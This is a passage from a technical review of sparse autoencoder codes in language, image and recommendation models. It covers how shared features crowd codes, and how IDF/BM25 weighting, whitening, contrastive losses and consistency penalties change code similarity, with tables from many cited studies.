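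Support overlap is much less sensitive to a few strong features. In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025) used it to cluster documents, with an SAE of 65,536 features trained on Llama 3.3 70B. They took each feature's maximum over a document and recorded only whether the feature was present.

To group texts by one property, they first discarded features with unrelated descriptions. This step would also discard most shared features. On 1,000 solutions to maths problems, they kept the 500 features with descriptions closest to "step by step reasoning". The clusters reflected how the solutions were written, such as their use of "First" and "Then", while clusters from ordinary text embeddings reflected the subject of the problem, such as money or time.

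Ignoring how strongly each feature activates does not help if many features are active in every document. Taking each feature's maximum activation over a long text makes that more likely, as Karne showed by finding near-complete overlap between unrelated sentences. Jiang and colleagues list as a limitation that SAEs, unlike text embeddings, are not optimised for similarity.

### Lists of top features

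Researchers often read a code by listing its strongest features, and a shared feature can come first in every list. Park, Kim and Ko (2025) give an example in *Decoding Dense Embeddings* from SimLM, a search model that turns each passage into a single vector. They trained SAEs on the vectors of 8.8 million passages and compared each feature's raw strength with its strength after weighting by inverse document frequency (IDF). IDF is nearly the same logarithmic weight that Yang and colleagues used to match concepts, but with passages in place of concepts. The table shows five features of a passage about prices and incomes in the 1960s. The last column is calculated from the ratio of the two strengths, assuming natural logarithms.

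| Description of the feature | Raw strength | Weighted strength | Passages on which it fires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definitions and concept distinctions | 4.94 | 0.00 | over 99.9% |
| Historical financial and social benchmarks, 1960 | 0.90 | 5.80 | 0.16% |
| Fact-based encyclopedic prose | 0.56 | 0.98 | 17% |
| Cultural and fashion evolution, 1960s–70s | 0.30 | 1.58 | 0.5% |
| Income-related financial contexts | 0.26 | 1.62 | 0.2% |

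Without the weights, the top feature describes almost any passage. With them, the top feature describes this one.

The first row may also be a rare published example of latent degeneration in a trained SAE. The SAE uses about 32 features per passage. Even if all the features missing from the table were as strong as the second feature, the first would account for about half of the code's squared length. If most passages resembled this one, the mean code cosine would be at least about 0.5. But Park and colleagues show these strengths for only one passage, and its code describes the whole passage rather than a single token.

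### Places in a TopK code

Weighting can correct a list or a search, but it cannot free the places that shared features occupy in a TopK code. In the always-on population, 4 of the 64 places (6%) go to features that do not distinguish tokens. The loss could be much larger in Qwen-2.5-7B, where ordinary tokens had an average of 27 active features partly aligned with PC1, although some of those may also carry content. The decoder bias could supply a constant without using any of the 64 places.

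Naihin and Stambler provide indirect evidence of this harm. The features that only their standard SAE learned fired mainly on long activations and added almost nothing to the accuracy of probes that used five features. The features that only their cosine-scored SAE learned added 7.8%. The features unique to the standard SAE may still encode something about length that the probes did not test.

### How down-weighting common features works

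Search engines face the same problem with words. Nearly every English document contains "the", so a match on it is no evidence that a document is relevant. BM25, a standard formula for ranking documents by the words they share with a query, handles this with IDF weights. Applied to SAE codes, with features in place of words, the score of document $d$ for query $q$ is

$$\text{score}(q, d) = \sum_j \text{IDF}_j \; q_j \; \frac{(k_1 + 1)\, d_j}{d_j + k_1\,(1 - b + b\, L_d / \bar{L})}$$

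where $q_j$ and $d_j$ are the strengths of feature $j$, $L_d$ is the sum of the document's strengths, $\bar{L}$ is the average of that sum over all documents, and $k_1$ and $b$ are constants.

In a large collection, the IDF of a feature that occurs in a fraction $p$ of documents is about $\ln(1/p)$. This is 0 for a feature that occurs everywhere, 0.1 at 90%, 0.7 at 50% and 4.6 at 1%. In the always-on population, the large features get a weight of 0 and the smaller ones, which fire on about 2% of tokens, get 3.9. Multiplying each code by these weights before taking the cosine gives 0.33 for the related pair and 0 for the unrelated one, the same as deleting the large features. The correction would still work if the large features fired on only 90% of tokens, because two unrelated tokens that both had them would score only 0.02.

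The fraction in the formula limits the effect of any single large entry. With $k_1 = 1.5$ and a document of average length, an entry of 30 becomes 2.4 and an entry of 1.5 becomes 1.25, so a 20-fold difference shrinks to less than twofold before the IDF weights apply. The term with $L_d$ prevents documents from ranking higher only because their total strengths are large.

IDF depends on how often a feature fires, not on how much its strength varies, so it would remove a feature that is active on every token even if the differences in its strength carry information. Subtracting each feature's average would keep that variation but would replace most of the zeros with small negative numbers, and fast search depends on those zeros. IDF can also exaggerate noise, because a feature that fires by accident on a few documents gets one of the largest weights.

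### Evidence from search systems

*Latent Terms* applied BM25 to SAEs trained on the token vectors of existing text-search models. It summed the codes of all the tokens in a text and took the square root of each entry. The table compares BM25-style scoring with a plain dot product in this system and in the one by Park and colleagues. nDCG@10 is higher when relevant documents rank nearer the top of the first ten results. MRR@10 is the average across queries of one divided by the rank of the first relevant result, or zero if the first ten contain none.

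| System | Measure | BM25-style score | Plain dot product |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Latent Terms*, five datasets | nDCG@10 | 0.582 | 0.381 |
| Park and colleagues, 32 active features | MRR@10 | 0.343 | 0.274 |
| Park and colleagues, 128 active features | MRR@10 | 0.368 | 0.316 |
| SPLADE-v3, five datasets | nDCG@10 | 0.455 | 0.568 |

SPLADE-v3 is a search model, not an SAE. Its developers trained it to produce sparse word weights, with a penalty that discourages very common terms. Its codes do worse with BM25, as we would expect if BM25 helps SAE codes mainly by correcting for features that are too common.

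However, the gaps in these comparisons reflect more than IDF, because the plain dot product also lacks the limit on large entries and the adjustment for length. They still show that plain comparison of such codes works badly. Both SAE systems compare whole texts, so their results, like those of Yang and colleagues, do not give the mean cosine between the codes of single tokens.

A simpler remedy is to delete common features. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) discards features that fire on more than 10% of inputs before it compares nearest neighbours across models. Deleting too many can hurt retrieval. When *Latent Terms* removed the most frequent 1% of its 32,768 features, nDCG@10 on a large web-search dataset fell by 1%. Removing 10% lowered it by 8.3%, so many fairly common features helped to distinguish documents. The small loss at 1% is weaker evidence for deletion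 than it seems, because BM25 had already given many of those features little weight.

### Why common features do not always hurt

*Visual Words Meet BM25* (Han, Park and Seo, 2026) found a much smaller benefit from BM25 in image search. The SAE encodes each of an image's 729 patches with 16 features. The researchers summed the patch codes and kept only the 16 strongest features of the whole image. BM25 and the plain dot product then differed by at most 2% on most of the seven datasets.

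Han and colleagues explain that keeping the strongest features already removes the common ones. That cannot be the whole explanation, because 0.25–1.83% of the features still in use after this step occurred in more than half of the images. Another possible reason is that a feature present at similar strength in most images adds nearly the same amount to most scores, so it hardly changes their order.

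The IDF correction fails when nearly every feature is common. In a separate test on bird photographs, Han and colleagues increased the number of active features per patch, and the share of searches whose first result was correct fell from 51% with 16 features to 40% with 64 and 4% with 128. With so many features per patch, almost every feature occurs somewhere in almost every image, so almost every IDF weight approaches zero. This drop does not show that the codes had lost their information, because feature strengths could still have differed between images.

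Plain cosine between codes can also work well in practice. In *The Future is Sparse*, Kasalický, Spišák and colleagues (2025) built an SAE for a commercial recommendation service and tested it on about 8.5 million users per variant. Each code had 4,096 entries, 32 of them nonzero. Recommending items by the cosine between codes raised the click-through rate by 3.44% over an older model. A standard compression method that used as much memory as the codes raised it by 1.89%, and the uncompressed embeddings, which take 12 times as much memory, raised it by 4.86%.

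This SAE has three unusual features that may help. It rescales every input to length one, is trained to preserve the input's direction rather than its exact values, and allows negative entries, so products of opposite sign can cancel. Kasalický and colleagues also compared codes through their reconstructions, using the decoder's Gram matrix. This was more accurate in offline tests but slower, since two codes with 32 nonzero entries each require about 1,000 products instead of at most 32. If the reconstructions also contain the shared component, comparing them does not remove it.

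### Training codes for comparison

Wen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Matryoshka*, changed the training instead of the scoring. Their method, contrastive sparse representation, adds a second loss to a TopK SAE. For a batch of $B$ inputs with codes $z_1, \ldots, z_B$, it is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cl}} = -\frac{1}{B} \sum_i \log \frac{\exp(z_i \cdot z_i)}{\exp(z_i \cdot z_i) + \sum_{j \neq i} \exp(z_i \cdot z_j)}$$

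The loss falls when a code's dot product with itself grows relative to its dot products with other codes. Wen and colleagues tested the method with 32 active features on embeddings from the text model NV-Embed-V2. They trained each SAE on one part of a dataset and tested it on another. The table shows averages over three datasets per task.

| Task | Plain SAE | With contrastive loss | Original embedding |
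|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | 83.6 | 86.5 | 88.5 |
| Clustering | 52.8 | 55.2 | 56.0 |
| Search | 50.1 | 55.6 | 61.5 |

Scores rose on all nine datasets, and the average gain was largest in search, which compares codes most directly. This fits the idea that standard SAEs produce codes poorly suited to comparison, but it does not show that a shared component was the reason. In a separate test on image embeddings, the contrastive loss also reduced the number of dead features, and having fewer dead features could by itself improve all three tasks.

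The formula is a further reason for doubt, because a constant component on its own features adds the same amount to every dot product in the fraction, including $z_i \cdot z_i$, and so cancels out. This loss therefore puts no direct pressure on a perfectly constant component. It can still lower the mean code cosine by enlarging the parts that differ, or by encouraging the SAE to replace constant features in the code with more distinctive ones.

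### Inflated monosemanticity scores

A shared component can also distort the evaluation of an SAE when it is in vectors other than the codes. One common way to score whether an image feature has a single meaning is to collect the images that activate it, embed them with a separate model and average the cosines between the embeddings. *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* shows that the score depends heavily on the embedding model.

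If the average cosine between unrelated images is $c$, a feature that fires on a random set of images scores about $c$ instead of zero. Suppose every embedding has the same common part, and the remaining parts of a feature's images have an average cosine of $r$. The score is then

$$c + (1 - c)\,r$$

The first column of numbers below comes from the study, and the second applies this formula to a moderately coherent feature.

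| Scoring model | Average cosine between images | Predicted score at r = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.52 | 0.66 |
| BLIP2 | 0.33 | 0.53 |
| DINOv3 | 0.07 | 0.35 |

A CLIP feature with no coherent meaning would therefore outscore a moderately coherent DINOv3 feature. In the study, CLIP scored highest in every configuration and DINOv3 generally scored lowest. If the assumption about the common part holds, subtracting $c$ and dividing by $1 - c$ would put the three models' scores on the same scale.

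The study also proposes a remedy that compares images by their SAE codes instead of their embeddings. The method counts a feature as active when its strength exceeds its average on the training data, then calculates the support overlap between images that share the feature. This narrowed the gap between models, but CLIP still scored highest in 13 of 18 configurations, so its lead may be partly real.

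To find out which score is more useful, the study deleted the features most relevant to an image class and measured how much a classifier's accuracy on that class fell. It then correlated this drop with each score across 18 SAEs per model. The results below are for four deleted features.

| Model | Overlap-based score | Embedding-based score |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.86 | 0.65 |
| BLIP2 | 0.62 | 0.75 |
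| DINOv3 | 0.88 | 0.89 |

The overlap-based score did better on CLIP, where inflation was greatest, but worse on BLIP2, where inflation was also considerable. The 18 SAEs differed in sparsity, which could affect both the scores and the fall in accuracy, so the correlations are modest evidence for either score.

The cosines of 0.52, 0.33 and 0.07 are between the embeddings used for scoring, not between the SAE codes. The codes may be much less similar to each other, since even an untrained TopK SAE can reduce a cosine of about 0.5 between activations to about 0.13 between codes. In one of the study's DINOv3 SAEs, the overlap-based score averaged 0.084, so even images that activated the same feature usually had few other features in common.

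Crowded codes would still affect the overlap-based score. A feature that fires on every image with slightly varying strength exceeds its own average on roughly half of them, so two unrelated images would both count as having it about a quarter of the time. A few such features would barely change the score, but many would make unrelated images score as similar again.

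## What makes codes more distinct, and does that improve the features?

Researchers can make codes more distinct by changing the activations an SAE receives or the loss that trains it. Mean-centring subtracts one vector from the activations, PC1 bypass removes one direction, and whitening rescales every direction. Contrastive losses act directly on the similarity between codes. Several of these methods have improved features in some way, but the size of the improvement has not corresponded closely to the similarity of the codes.

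### Whitening the activations

PCA whitening subtracts the mean activation $\mu$, then splits the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ into principal components (the columns of $E$) and the variances along them (the diagonal of $D$):

$$\Sigma = E D E^\top, \qquad z = D^{-1/2} E^\top (x - \mu)$$

Multiplying by $E^\top$ rotates the activation onto the principal components, and $D^{-1/2}$ divides each coordinate by its standard deviation.

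Suppose a centred activation has two entries, each with a variance of 50.5, and their covariance is 49.5. The principal components point along (1, 1) and (1, −1), with variances of 100 and 1. Whitening divides the first coordinate by 10 and leaves the second alone, so four equally common tokens at (±10, ±1) move to (±1, ±1). An SAE with one feature for each direction of each component then gives these code cosines:

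| Pair of tokens | Before whitening | After whitening |
|---|---|---|
| Same side of PC1, opposite sides of PC2 | 0.99 | 0.50 |
| Opposite sides of PC1, same side of PC2 | 0.01 | 0.50 |
| Opposite sides of both | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 0.33 | 0.33 |

The rescaling removes the pairs of nearly identical codes but leaves the mean code cosine unchanged. A constant offset would raise the mean cosine, but the centring step has already removed that offset.

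Whitening should help with massive activations too. If 1% of tokens have them, those tokens are about 10 standard deviations from the mean along PC1 after whitening. In a model with 768 dimensions, the other whitened coordinates have a typical squared length of 767, so PC1 would account for only about 11% of such a token's squared length. The codes of these tokens should become more distinct if the tokens differ in other directions.

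In *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning*, Sarawatula and Klindt (2026) tested whitening on layer 8 of Pythia-160M and layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. They trained ReLU and TopK SAEs with 16,384 and 65,536 features and scored them with SAEBench. Its spurious correlation removal (SCR) test deletes features linked to a confounding property, such as gender in a classifier of professions, and measures how well this removes the property's influence. Its targeted probe perturbation (TPP) test deletes features linked to one class and checks whether only the classifier for that class gets worse. Higher is better in every row of the table.

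| | ReLU | ReLU, whitened | TopK | TopK, whitened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, one feature | 0.757 | 0.812 | 0.754 | 0.809 |
| SCR | 0.176 | 0.271 | 0.311 | 0.304 |
| TPP | 0.021 | 0.098 | 0.141 | 0.152 |
| Variance explained | 0.813 | 0.772 | 0.837 | 0.794 |
| Loss recovered | 0.980 | 0.954 | 0.990 | 0.968 |

The paper's headline gains come from different types of SAE. The 7.3% gain in sparse probing comes from TopK SAEs, whose SCR and TPP scores did not change significantly. The gains of 54% in SCR and 372% in TPP come from ReLU SAEs. The TPP gain is so large because the score rose by 0.078 from a baseline close to zero. The same rise from the TopK baseline would be a gain of 55%. Whitened ReLU SAEs still scored below ordinary TopK SAEs on SCR and TPP, so the most dependable benefit is the rise of about 5.5 percentage points in sparse probing.

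Whitening reduced the loss recovered by less than 3%, but the share of the loss that the SAEs failed to recover more than doubled, from 2.0% to 4.6% with ReLU and from 1.0% to 3.2% with TopK. Sarawatula and Klindt suggest that whitened SAEs use capacity on directions that contain only noise, because whitening gives weak directions the same scale as strong ones.

A two-dimensional simulation suggests one reason whitening might help. Sarawatula and Klindt mixed two sparse signals and tried about a million pairs of candidate feature directions. The pairs that gave the sparsest codes matched the true directions on the whitened data but not on the raw data. This result may not hold for SAEs, because they have many more features than dimensions, while the simulation had equal numbers of each.

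### How a contrastive loss works

A contrastive loss compares the codes in a batch. For each code $i$, researchers choose a set $P(i)$ of positives, which should resemble it, and a set $N(i)$ of negatives, which should not. If $s_{ij}$ is the cosine between two codes, one form of the widely used InfoNCE loss is

$$\ell_i = -\log \frac{\sum_{j \in P(i)} e^{s_{ij}/\tau}}{\sum_{j \in P(i)} e^{s_{ij}/\tau} + \sum_{j \in N(i)} e^{s_{ij}/\tau}}$$

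Lowering the temperature $\tau$ makes small differences in cosine count more. Raising a pair's cosine by 0.1 multiplies its term in the sums by 1.1 at $\tau = 1$ and by 4.2 at $\tau = 0.07$.

A constant component cancels out of the dot-product loss that Wen and colleagues used, but not out of this cosine-based loss. In the always-on population, the related pair had a cosine of 0.976 and the unrelated pair 0.964. With one positive, 100 negatives and $\tau = 0.1$, the loss is 4.50, barely below the 4.62 it would be if all pairs were equally similar. Without the four large features, the cosines are 0.33 and 0, and the loss falls to 1.52. Training can therefore lower the loss by shrinking the shared component.

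Zehavi, Jourdan and Aïvodji (2026) prove in *Neuralyzing the Trace* that, for codes without negative entries, the loss is lowest when every positive pair has a cosine of 1 and every negative pair has a cosine of 0. Codes from the same group then point in exactly the same direction and share no active features with codes from other groups. This separates the groups perfectly but makes the codes within each group completely degenerate. Only the reconstruction error preserves the differences within a group.

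### Separating concepts in an image generator

*Disentangled Sparse Representations for Concept-Separated Diffusion Unlearning* (Kim, Jung and colleagues, 2026) used a contrastive loss to stop an image generator from generating chosen concepts. It built on SAeUron, which trains an SAE on Stable Diffusion's activations, finds the features most specific to a concept and multiplies them by a negative number during generation. If two concepts share features, suppressing one concept damages the other.

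The new method, SAEParate, labels each activation with the concept in its prompt. Its loss treats activations with the same label as positives and the rest as negatives. It compares codes averaged over the image, with more weight on the regions most relevant to the concept's words. SAEParate also adds a hidden layer to the encoder, which lets it separate concepts that a single linear step cannot.

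The hardest test was to remove one combination, such as dogs in cartoon style, while keeping dogs in other styles and other subjects in cartoon style. SAEParate averaged 95% over four measures of removal and retention, compared with 57% for SAeUron and 66% for the best earlier method. When Kim and colleagues trained SAeUron for as many epochs as SAEParate, it did no better at removing single objects, so longer training does not explain SAEParate's gain on that task.

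They also tested the contrastive loss and the hidden layer separately, on single objects and with less training data:

| SAE | Similarity between concepts' average codes | Success at removing the object | Average of removal and retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.73 | 58% | 84% |
| Contrastive loss only | 0.71 | 84% | 90% |
| Hidden layer only | 0.64 | 48% | 81% |
| Both | 0.06 | 96% | 95% |

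The hidden layer alone reduced the similarity between concepts more than the contrastive loss alone did, but it made removal less successful. The contrastive loss improved removal by 26 percentage points while barely changing the similarity. The SAE with the most distinct codes performed best, but similarity did not reliably predict performance across these four SAEs. The similarity values compare averages over many activations, so they overstate how alike single codes are.

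The separation made reconstruction somewhat worse, raising the fraction of variance unexplained from 0.172 to 0.217, although the generated images matched their prompts about as well as before. Removal was also only partly robust. Its success rate fell from 95% to 50% when attackers optimised prompts to bring removed objects back, compared with a fall from 84% to 34% for SAeUron.

### Separating one author from the background

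Zehavi and colleagues applied a contrastive loss to language models. Their method, SCALPEL, is meant to suppress a model's knowledge of particular invented authors in the TOFU dataset. Tokens from texts about the same author, including paraphrases and back-translations, are positives. The negatives are tokens from general encyclopedia text and from texts about authors the model should retain knowledge of.

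SCALPEL divides the code into two blocks, one for structure that all the texts share and one for the target author. Researchers remove features only from the author block, so the shared structure stays in the code.

Zehavi and colleagues measured the average cosine between codes for the same author on held-out tokens from Qwen2.5-1.5B, then subtracted the average cosine between those codes and background codes. They also measured the selectivity of the best features. A feature's selectivity is its average strength on the author divided by its average strength on the background.

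| SAE | Same-author cosine minus background cosine | Selectivity of the top five features |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction and sparsity only | −0.01 | 1.9 |
| With contrastive loss | 0.27 | 4.0 |
| SCALPEL | 0.43 | 24.5 |

In the plain SAE, two tokens about the same author had codes no more similar than those of a token about that author and a background token. A near-zero gap between these two similarities also occurs when all codes are dissimilar, so it does not prove that codes are crowded.

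Zehavi and colleagues attribute the small gap to the reconstruction loss, which rewards an SAE for capturing large components. In the Qwen model, the three strongest background directions had 329 times the variance of the three strongest directions that remained in the author texts once the background directions were removed. Qwen's massive activations may account for part of this difference.

In all three model families tested, SCALPEL preserved more of the model's other abilities than the plain SAE did at the same level of forgetting. It was also competitive with two methods that change the model's weights. Features with higher selectivity generally caused less collateral damage. Zehavi and colleagues attribute the exceptions partly to the selectivity score, which does not take the decoder direction into account. SCALPEL filters the model's activations and does not erase the knowledge from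 its weights.

### Choosing the pairs

Both methods need someone to specify which inputs belong together, and they separate only what that grouping distinguishes. For example, SCALPEL does not contrast two authors who are both to be forgotten, so those two authors may share features.

*Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* pairs adjacent tokens, so it needs no labels. It applies the loss to 20% of the features and leaves the rest to track individual words. On Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B, probes detected the topic and the source text more accurately from these codes than from standard ones, and detected parts of speech as accurately or slightly less so. The method still assumes that neighbouring tokens share meaning.

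*Interpreting Video Representations with Spatio-Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) applies the same approach to neighbouring patches of video. Accurate reconstruction and codes suited to a task compete for the same 64 active features, so the weight of the contrastive term sets the trade-off between them.

### Random noise did not push features apart

Baker and Li (2025), in *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders*, expected random noise to spread features out. Their encoder adds noise with a standard deviation of 1 to each raw score $\mu_i$ before TopK selects the largest. They reasoned that each feature would then occupy a blurred region, and that features would move apart to avoid overlapping. The loss also includes a term, the KL divergence from a standard normal distribution, which in this design reduces to

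$$\frac{1}{2} \sum_i \mu_i^2$$

This penalty depends on the size of the scores but not on the angles between codes or between features. Halving every score cuts the penalty to a quarter and leaves every cosine unchanged.

The experiment, on Pythia-70M, contradicted the hypothesis. Only 1,227 features activated in the variational SAE, compared with 6,970 in the standard one. Reconstruction was generally worse, and Baker and Li found no improvement in interpretability. They think the penalty caused the dead features by pushing down even the scores that TopK does not select.

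The variational SAE reached higher peak scores on SCR (0.207 against 0.052) and TPP (0.256 against 0.236). Baker and Li think this probably reflects the smaller number of live features rather than better organisation. Gains on these two tests are therefore hard to interpret when the number of live features also changes.

In an earlier write-up on a one-layer model, Baker, Li and colleagues (2025) compared decoder directions. With 64 active features, the average cosine was slightly higher in the variational SAE (0.0058) than in the standard one (0.0001), the opposite of what they had expected. They also found at least one feature that fired strongly and consistently in both kinds of SAE, so the noise had not removed the kind of feature most likely to make different tokens' codes point the same way.

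### Feature starvation

Chaudhry, Yano and Monod (2026), in *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders*, argue that features die because many decoder directions are similar. A small change in the activation can then switch the best sparse code from one set of features to another, and a one-step encoder cannot follow such jumps, so it leaves some features inactive. The proposed remedy, the adaptive elastic net, uses the penalty

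$$\lambda_1 \sum_i w_i f_i + \lambda_2 \sum_i f_i^2$$

The weight $w_i$ is small for features with a high average activation and large for those with a low one. The squared term makes the best code change more smoothly and penalizes one large entry more than several small ones with the same sum.

The table compares this method with TopK at about 128 active features. Neither used an auxiliary loss such as AuxK, so the TopK SAEs lacked their usual protection against dead features.

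| | TopK | Adaptive elastic net |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M: dead features | 12.0% | 3.1% |
| Pythia-70M: share of total activation in the top 10% of features | 86% | 48% |
| Pythia-70M: variance explained | 0.904 | 0.854 |
| Llama 3.1 8B: dead features | 80.3% | 39.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B: variance explained | 0.656 | 0.469 |

The activation shares allow a rough estimate of the mean code cosine on Pythia, whose SAEs had 4,096 features. If all active entries are equally strong, the top 10% of features all fire at one rate, and the rest all fire at another, the expected cosine is about 0.23 for TopK and 0.08 for the elastic net. So the elastic net's codes were probably more distinct, but Chaudhry and colleagues did not evaluate whether its features were easier to interpret.

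Some of the similarity between codes may have shifted to the dictionary's decoder directions. On Pythia with about 32 active features, the 90th percentile of similarity between decoder directions was 0.33 for TopK and 0.63 for the elastic net. On Llama, however, the elastic net had the lower value at every sparsity level.

A constant offset may explain part of the starvation in the group's synthetic test. All 1,024 true features in that test contained a common direction, and 97.7% of TopK features died, compared with 40.9% for the elastic net. If the 16 active features on each input had equal, positive strengths, the data had an outlier severity of about 12. At that severity, the formula from Simon and colleagues predicts that about 96% of TopK features in an SAE of the same width would be dead before training began. Centring the data might have prevented many of these deaths.

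### Consistency can make codes more alike

Standard sparsity penalties can lower the cosine between codes by making the features worse. Suppose one token is about mathematics in general and another is about algebra. The general concept has strength 4 on both tokens, and the second also has an algebra component of strength 3. An SAE can represent them with separate features or let the algebra feature absorb the general concept:

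| | Separate features | Absorbed |
|---|---|---|
| Decoder directions | (1, 0) and (0, 1) | (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6) |
| Code of the general token | (4, 0) | (4, 0) |
| Code of the algebra token | (4, 3) | (0, 5) |
| Active entries in total | 3 | 2 |
| Sum of strengths | 11 | 9 |
| Code cosine | 0.8 | 0 |
| Sum of column lengths | 8.7 | 9.0 |

The codes with and without absorption both reconstruct the tokens perfectly. TopK favours absorption because it uses fewer active entries, and L1 favours it because the strengths have a smaller sum. But with absorption, the mathematics feature no longer fires on algebra, and the codes of two related tokens share no active entries. *C²R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves that this preference holds in the general two-feature case and traces it to penalties that treat each input separately.

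Their remedy uses the last row of the table. It treats each feature's values across a batch as a column and penalises the sum of the columns' Euclidean lengths. The penalty also discourages splitting a concept between features that are active on different tokens. A feature with strength 1 on 200 tokens has a column of length 14.1. If two features each cover 100 of those tokens instead, their columns' lengths add up to 20, although the sum of strengths is 200 in both cases.

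Jin and colleagues apply the penalty only between a feature and its nearest neighbour in the dictionary, so that unrelated features do not merge, and weight it by the squared cosine between the two decoder vectors. They report less splitting and absorption with no loss of reconstruction quality. The theoretical guarantee requires the general feature to be much stronger overall than the specific component. In their SAEs, 88% of 4,555 absorbed pairs met this condition.

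In both examples, consistency makes related codes more similar, and in the mathematics one their cosine rises from 0 to 0.8. If a concept occurred on nearly every token, merging its fragments would also raise the mean code cosine, even though the feature would now describe the concept better.

### Why the mean code cosine is a poor training target

Although the mean code cosine would be easy to compute for each batch and add to a training loss, an SAE can lower it in several ways without learning better features. The table compares versions of the earlier example of "river" and "seven" with an always-on feature of strength 10. Every version produces exactly the same reconstructions.

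| How the SAE stores the shared component | Code cosine | Active features it uses | Cosine of reconstructions without the decoder bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| One feature at strength 10 | 0.93 | 1 | 0.96 |
| 100 copies that take turns at strength 10 | 0.009 on average | 1 | 0.96 |
| 100 copies, all at strength 0.1 | 0.13 | 100 | 0.96 |
| One feature at strength 0.1, with a decoder direction 100 times as long | 0.002 | 1 | 0.96 |
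| The decoder bias | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Only the decoder bias frees a place in the code. The most worrying alternative is for copies of a feature to be active on different tokens, because this uses 99 more features without changing L0, the sum of strengths or the reconstruction error. An L0 limit discourages activating all the copies at once, but the squared term in an elastic net favors it. Fixing the length of decoder directions rules out the longer direction. Multiplying each entry by the length of its decoder direction before taking the cosine, as Zehavi and colleagues do, also rules it out.

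*Rethinking SAE Evaluation* found sharded features in trained SAEs, which resemble copies of one feature that take turns firing. The encoder would have to select which copy fires using some property of the token, such as the word itself. One copy might fire on "the" and another on "of". Each would look like a clear feature for one word, and an automated description could score well even though both features only add the same constant.

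Comparing reconstructions without the decoder bias exposes all three tricks, since the cosine stays at 0.96. The gap in cosine between related and unrelated pairs is another useful check. In the always-on population, the gap is only 0.012. It would be the same if 100 copies of the four large features took turns being active, because a related pair using different copies would have a cosine of 0.012 and an unrelated pair would have a cosine of 0. Removing the large features raises the gap to 0.33.

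The gap can also mislead, because an SAE could widen it by giving every token in a document the same code. Researchers should also measure how much codes vary within a document and compare reconstruction error at the same L0. Searching for features that have similar decoder directions but fire on different tokens would reveal copies. The number of live features also matters, because the variational SAE scored higher on SCR and TPP with far fewer of them.
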